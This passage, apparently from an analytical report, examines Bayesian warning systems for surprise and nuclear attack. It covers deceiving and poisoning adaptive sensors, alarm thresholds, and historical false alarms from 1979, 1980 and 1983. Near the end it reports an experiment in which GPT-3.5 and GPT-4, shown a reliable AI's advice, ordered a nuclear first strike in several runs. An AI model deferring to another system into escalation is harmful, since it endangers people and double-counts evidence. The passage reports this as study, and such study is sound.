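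An attacker model also protects only against the kinds of attack it includes, or similar ones. Arce and colleagues assume that the training data are clean, so their method doesn't address poisoning. One of their models learned to generate attacks without a fixed strategy, so the attacks didn't have to be listed. It classified 60 percent of the digits correctly under the same attack.

### Physically independent sensors

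Adding a different kind of sensor avoids much of the trade-off, because it makes forgery harder without weakening real alarms. Faking a radar echo, a heat signature and a photograph of the same bomber is much harder than faking one of them. The rule in nuclear warning that two types of sensor should confirm an attack is based on the same reasoning.

But sensors that work on different physical principles can still err together if one adversary tries to deceive both. Suppose the adversary tries to trigger a false alarm on one quiet day in 100, and each attempt triggers each of two sensors half the time, independently of the other. When both sensors alarm, the probability of attack is then 0.25, compared with 0.90 without deception. If the adversary instead made separate attempts on each sensor, on independently chosen days, the probability would be about 0.80. Most of the drop therefore comes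 from targeting both sensors on the same day, and the adversary controls that timing.

Extra sensors also don't help when the deception consists of real events. In 1973, Egypt presented its troop movements towards the Suez Canal as an exercise. A second kind of sensor would have confirmed the movements, which Israeli intelligence already knew about. An extra sensor helps in such a case only if it observes something an exercise wouldn't include, such as the evacuation of Soviet families.

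### Protecting what the system learns

An adversary can also target the learned parameters, and the defences against that work more slowly. One is to run a frozen copy of the model, with parameters from a period the staff trusts, beside the adaptive one. In the earlier example of a base that slowly fills with vehicles, the adaptive model never raised an alarm while the count rose from 129 to 229. A frozen model that still expected 100 vehicles would have raised one on the third day.

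Comparing the two models can also show how much recent data have changed an alarm's weight as evidence. After three provoked false alarms, the changepoint method gives the next alarm a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while the frozen model still gives it 95. Officials would see the resulting probabilities, 0.001 and 0.087, side by side and could ask which of the three earlier alarms anyone had explained.

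The disagreement shows that something has changed, but not whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a new routine. A frozen model also goes out of date. A model frozen before 1968 would have raised an alarm at every Egyptian exercise for five years, and officials would probably have stopped listening to it well before the real attack. A model frozen in 1972 would already have been fitted to data that included the exercises.

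Freezing the weights on different versions of a model can also make the probabilities worse. Arce and colleagues' online defence uses each new image to adjust these weights, while their offline defence keeps them fixed. Under the strong attack, the two had similar accuracy (0.81 online and 0.77 offline), but the offline defence had a much higher loss, 10.7 compared with 4.1.

A limit on how fast parameters may change is a compromise between freezing them and letting them adapt freely. Suppose the estimated false-alarm rate can rise by at most 10 percent a month. Three provoked alarms can then raise it only from 0.010 to 0.011, and the next alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 86. An adversary would have to provoke alarms for two years to raise the estimate tenfold. That deters an impatient adversary but might not deter a patient one, since Egypt kept up its exercises for five years.

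The limit also slows the system's response to real changes in the sensor. If a fault raised the false-alarm rate to 0.1, the system would take two years to learn the new rate. In the first month it would report a probability of about 0.08 after each alarm, when the correct figure is 0.009, and the sensor would produce about three false alarms a month. The staff therefore needs a way to override the limit when a technician confirms a fault, but an adversary with access to the maintenance records could abuse the override.

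The last defence is to review data before the system learns from them. Reviewers can catch invented events, wrong labels and duplicate records, but they are much less likely to notice missing ones. In the radon example from Naveiro and colleagues, the attacker only deleted measurements, so the remaining ones were all correct. Only a separate log of what the sensors had sent that the attacker couldn't alter would have revealed the gap. Review also can't stop an adversary who holds real exercises to influence what the system learns, since the records of those exercises are accurate.

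Naveiro and colleagues point out that defenders can use the attack method themselves to find out how few records a decision depends on. In the record of 300 quiet days, it would pick out the three days with false alarms. The staff could then check those three by hand and skip most of the other 297. But the method can only rank records still in the data, so the staff should run it before an attacker can delete any.

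## Turning a probability into a warning

Even with a perfectly calibrated probability of attack, a warning staff has to weigh other factors in deciding when to raise the alarm. These are how much harm a needless warning or a missed attack would do, and how long the staff can safely wait for better evidence.

### The alarm threshold

Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the staff warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, since the warning is needless when no attack is coming. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. The two costs are equal when p is at the

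alarm threshold = F / (F + M)

and above that it is cheaper to warn. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The formula assumes that a timely warning prevents all the harm. If the response would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 0.04.

In the running example, one alarm gives a probability of 0.087. If a false warning has a loss of 1 and a missed event has a loss of 50, the staff should warn, because the expected loss is 0.9 with a warning and 4.3 without one.

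Suppose a model outputs 0.03 when the true probability is 0.01. The staff warns, with an expected loss of 0.99, when the expected loss from staying silent is only 0.50. The same threefold overestimate does no harm if the model outputs 0.3 instead of 0.1, because the staff should warn in both cases. Calibration therefore matters most near the warning threshold. For surprise attacks, that threshold is usually a small probability, and small probabilities are the hardest to check.

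The choice of costs can matter as much as the evidence:

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Alarm threshold | Warn after an alarm (0.087)? | Warn after a silent day (0.00005)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | No | No |
| 50 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | Yes | Yes |

In the bottom row, the staff should warn whatever the sensor does, so the country would be on alert permanently.

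False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. The fourth needless warning in a year does more harm than the first, because officials have started to ignore the warnings. In the earlier example of an adversary that mobilizes 20 times and sends the troops home each time, the probability of attack after the next mobilization falls from 0.31 to 0.03. That is still above the 0.02 threshold, so by the formula the staff should keep warning, but 97 of every 100 such warnings would be false, and few governments would tolerate that for long.

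The opposite mistake is to wait until there is no doubt. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that planners who count on unambiguous warning can suffer badly for wanting certainty. They have set the formula's threshold close to 1, as if a false alarm were far worse than a miss.

The threshold for acting on a warning depends on the response. Launching nuclear missiles at an attack that isn't happening is at least as bad as failing to retaliate for a real one, so the threshold for a launch is 0.5 or higher. Calling in extra analysts does almost no harm if the warning is false, so its threshold can be very low. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether the government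 can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it rules out other options too early. The answers help to estimate F, the harm from responding to a false alarm. For example, a visible deployment may frighten the adversary in a way that a private phone call won't.

### What waiting is worth

The formula compares warning now with never warning. Usually the staff can also wait.

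Suppose one sensor has alarmed, and a second, independent sensor with the same error rates will report tomorrow. Warning today has an expected loss of 0.91. If the staff waits and warns only if the second sensor also alarms, missing a real attack adds 0.087 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.22 to the expected loss, and warning after two false alarms adds 0.913 × 0.01 = 0.01. The total is 0.23, about a quarter of the expected loss from warning today.

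That assumes tomorrow's warning would still be in time. If the chance that it would come too late to stop a real attack is more than about one in six, the staff should warn today. In the earlier filter, preparations have a 0.1 probability of ending on any day, and some of them end in a stand-down, so waiting a day would be right. Waiting has no value if the new evidence couldn't change the decision. If a miss costs 100,000, for example, the staff should warn even if the second sensor gives no alert.

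### Pearl Harbor with the costs included

Blum and Paté-Cornell combine these calculations in their model of the ten days before Pearl Harbor. They first set prior probabilities for the Japanese carriers' target and for how urgent the carriers' orders were. They then use the filter to track where the carriers might be, project when the carriers could come within range of each target, and choose the type and time of alert with the lowest expected cost.

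The model starts with a probability of 85.5 percent that the target was Manila Bay and 9.5 percent that it was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. Ten days of radio silence raised the danger to Oahu only slightly. On December 6 the model still put the probability of an attack there within a week at 2.5 percent. One reason is that Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed the probability of silence was 0.8 whether the carriers were in home waters or far out in the Pacific. They assumed it was 0.2 for places such as the Mandate islands. Silence therefore made those places less likely, but it couldn't distinguish a fleet in port from one on its way to Hawaii. In the model, only the passing of time could make the second more likely relative to the first.

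The model recommended an alert for Oahu on December 2 even though the probability of an attack there was too small to show up on the paper's graph. It did so because Blum and Paté-Cornell assigned a loss of 1 to an attack on Oahu without warning and a loss of 0.00001 to an alert, which implies an alert threshold of roughly 1 in 100,000.

The model didn't recommend an immediate alert because it would have gained nothing. The carriers needed at least four and a half days to come within range, and the defenders needed only two days to respond. Delay was also useful because US commanders thought every week without war left them better prepared. The model therefore discounts later costs by 1.5 percent a day.

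The Navy Department sent a "war warning" on November 27. Its text, as given in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* (OLLI at George Mason University), lists the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii.

This analysis does not show that Bayesian methods would have saved the fleet. The recommendation depends mainly on the assumed costs. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how US leaders weighed those costs and chose the figures from their own sense of history. They report that the result is most sensitive to the cost of a missed attack. They also assume that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. They studied only one crisis, which ended in an attack. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 could also have sent the fleet to sea in many tense weeks that ended peacefully.

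Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that the model can't detect wrong inputs. If they had given Oahu a prior of zero, the model would not have produced an alert for it, however large the potential losses. Their more modest point, that officials should see the unlikely but disastrous outcomes as well as the most likely one, is sound.

### How missile warning grades its alarms

A missile warning leaves minutes for a decision, so the US military decided in advance what steps to follow. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. A threat assessment conference brings in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference brings in the president.

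From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. (GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980.)

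Two of the four incidents involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States. The sensors correctly detected the missiles, but even better sensors could not have determined their purpose. The other two incidents were computer failures.

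None of the command posts involved in these failures or in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 used an adaptive system, so the remarks below about what one might have done are inference.

### November 9, 1979: a simulation on live screens

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs missile warning, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation appeared on live displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

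The satellites and radars had detected nothing. This was strong evidence against an attack, since satellites would almost certainly have seen the exhaust of so many missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) puts the check against satellite data at six minutes after the alarm. The display was of almost no use for telling an attack from a test, because a good simulation looks the same as the real thing, so its likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1.

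Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. It might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million.

The National Security Archive dates one often-told false alarm to November 9, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. In Robert Gates's account, which the Archive reprints, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was going to phone President Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

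An adaptive classifier would probably have done worse than the officers if it had seen only the processed data. Developers lack real attacks to train on, so they would have used simulated ones, and the processed data would have matched those almost perfectly. If the classifier had also stored the event as a real attack, the error would have carried over into later estimates.

### June 1980: zeros that became twos

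On June 3, at about 2:26 a.m., a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the count jumped to 200 and stood at 2,020 six minutes after the first display. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until the twelfth minute, and soon afterwards showed 220 land-based missiles as having all landed already.

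The sensors had again detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts rejected the data within minutes. The direct lines from the sensors were clear, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons depend on knowing what data a real attack would produce, which in Bayesian terms is a judgment of the likelihood.

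The cause was a faulty circuit, worth 46 cents according to the National Security Archive. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. On June 6 the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

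Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war and that starting the engines was prudent. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the same false alert could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bayes' rule supports his argument, because a higher prior probability of attack would have made the same display more convincing.

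An adaptive system that treated each screen as another sensor would have given the alarm of June 6 less weight because of the one on June 3. That would have been right for the faulty line, but a real attack on June 7 would have appeared on the same line and been discounted too. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. A safer design would give the message line its own "faulty" state and leave the satellites' likelihood ratios unchanged.

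NORAD repaired its system by adding a program to compare outgoing messages with the incoming data, a screen to show what it was sending, and a test message that didn't look like an attack. The Strategic Air Command had been starting engines on any indication of attack, but now its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor lines before doing so under most conditions.

### September 26, 1983: five missiles

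The Soviet false alarm started with a satellite system that reported one US missile launch, then four more. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) attributes the reports to unusual sunlight passing through clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false.

The evidence for Petrov's reasoning comes mainly from interviews given decades later, and the accounts differ. According to BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he chose not to report the apparent launches to his superiors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he told his commander that the system was giving false information, though he was far from certain.

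Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. To use invented numbers, suppose one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while half of all satellite faults would look like a handful of launches. Seeing only five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack by 50. He also distrusted the satellites because they were new.

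Ground radar, which Petrov trusted more, also showed nothing. But it could detect missiles only well after launch. In the first minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not missiles had been launched, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and became strong evidence only later.

If Petrov put the chance of an attack at one half, he should have reported one under a threshold of 0.02. His decision makes sense if a report might have led to a nuclear launch, for which the threshold is far higher.

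An adaptive system could easily have made the alarm worse by counting the five launch detections as independent evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 95 for each, they would have turned starting odds of one in a billion into nearly 8 to 1 in favor of an attack. But all five had the same cause. A system that modeled how sunlight affects the satellite might have dismissed them, but only after someone had recorded and labeled enough similar reflections.

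### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two physically different types of sensor must agree before a government treats a missile attack as real. In the US system, satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor and ground radars track the missile itself. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can cause a false satellite detection, but the radars would not confirm it because the cloud doesn't produce a radar echo.

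If two independent sensors have the error rates of the running example, requiring both to raise an alarm cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 but increases the share of missed attacks from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. It also delays the warning, because radars detect land-based missiles several minutes after satellites do. Those missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles can arrive much sooner.

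In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered through the computers that processed and relayed the sensor readings. Having two sensor types would not have helped officers who saw only the combined result, because agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence when the same fault can affect both readings. The rule worked because the officers could look at the sensor data separately.

That is the main concern in Richter and Tom's April 2026 analysis of China, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They judge that China probably lacks this safeguard. It has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could apply the rule. But its military researchers mostly write about using machine learning to combine all the sensor data into a single fast verdict, which can make it hard to trace a detection back to one type of sensor.

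A fused probability of 0.90 could mean that two sensors alarmed, each with a likelihood ratio of 95, or that one sensor gave a reading with a ratio of about 180,000 while the other did not alarm. Bayes' rule treats the two cases alike, which is correct if the model is right. Dual phenomenology rejects the second case because the ratio of 180,000 might itself be the error. As a result, it gives up some of the advantages of fusion, such as continuing to work when one sensor fails.

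Richter and Tom say that it is difficult to be highly confident about such a secret subject. Much of their case rests on what Chinese journals don't discuss, which is weak evidence if the military would keep such a rule secret anyway. They list signs that would change their assessment, such as separate algorithms for each sensor type, or fused results that serve only as advice. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, and cite a 2021 article in the army's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against it.

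### Do people overrule the machine?

In all three cases, people rejected a computer's output. One experiment tested whether people would also reject advice from an AI system. In it, 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk estimate that supposedly came from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

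| Group | Share that ordered a strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error in the first four | 9.1% |

These shares correspond to roughly 3, 11 and 4 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human, so people may follow any adviser with a good record. Trusting such an adviser can be rational, but here the AI's estimate came from the same 25 indicators the participants could see, so those who added it to their own reading counted the same evidence twice.

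One visible failure brought the share of strikes back down. Because the AI's advice in the test case conflicted with the indicators, the experiment can't show whether the same people would also have ignored a correct warning.

A second experiment put language models in the participants' place, with ten runs per condition. With the reliable AI's advice, GPT-3.5 ordered a strike in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. Neither did so without advice. Both models are now very old, but anyone who plans to have one AI system check another's warnings should test whether the warnings sway the checker in the same way.

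### More time to decide, or less

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect it to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Agahi argues that analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite and radar data in a crisis, and that AI could sort it faster and help rule out false launches. Messmer adds that leaders could use the minutes saved to calm the crisis. Richter and Tom cite some Chinese analysts who are similarly optimistic.

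Critics doubt that leaders would get to use those minutes. The RSIS commentary points out that software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but working out what the other side intends takes as long as before. Leaders may feel they must respond at once, and the adversary may then react to the response. The worry is reasonable, because the Pentagon's request for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" allows alerts to go straight into an automated workflow.

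Operators may also rely too heavily on a warning system. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical operator who used to check each warning against the raw sensor data, until new software made those data inaccessible. Such a system would correctly report "no attack" almost every day, so its operators could come to think it more accurate than it is. Having a person in charge doesn't remove the danger. Messmer notes that US Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

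The historical cases support both sides to some extent. Better software might have recognized the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm, although, as Messmer points out, nuclear crises provide very little training data. The failures of 1979 and 1980 came from the computers themselves, so more software would have created more places for a fault. NORAD's remedy in 1980 was a program that compared messages with the data behind them, which needed no AI. The case for AI seems strongest for checks of this kind and weakest for a single verdict that nobody has time to examine.

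Governments can also gain time to decide without faster software. Falcone and colleagues want the president to be able to order a delayed strike that would go ahead even if communications failed, but to be able to cancel it if the warning proved false. In the earlier calculation, this lowers the chance that waiting would leave it too late to respond. The plan depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike, which they argue is likely. They acknowledge that an adversary could defeat it by faking an attack on several systems at once and then cutting communications.

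### What the operator should see

An operator cannot tell from a probability alone how much of it comes from the prior and how much from the evidence, as was the case with the low Israeli estimates in 1973. If the system raised its base rate last week because of unconfirmed alerts, and decoys caused those alerts, the probability is too high. The operator can suspect this only if the screen shows the current base rate, the previous one, the date of the change and the data that caused it. The screen needs to show recent changes to a sensor's false-alarm rate for the same reason.

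The incidents suggest that the screen should also show each type of sensor on its own line, with data that don't pass through the shared software. Test data should carry a permanent label. If a sensor has detected nothing, the screen should show whether it could have detected anything yet, since Petrov's radar could not have in the first minutes. It should also show the alarm threshold and the latest time at which a warning would still be useful.

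Blum and Paté-Cornell found that their model's final recommendation could look opaque, but its separate parts were much easier to follow. For example, an official could accept their estimate of the fleet's position and still reject the weight they gave to the drawbacks of an alert.

The display alone is unlikely to prevent over-reliance. Participants in the North Korea experiment could see all 25 indicators, yet nearly a third of those with a reliable AI adviser still followed it. Having seen the AI fail helped, so operators should practice on false alarms as well as on attacks. They also need drills in which the machine is right and the other data look harmless, or they may learn to dismiss every warning that surprises them.
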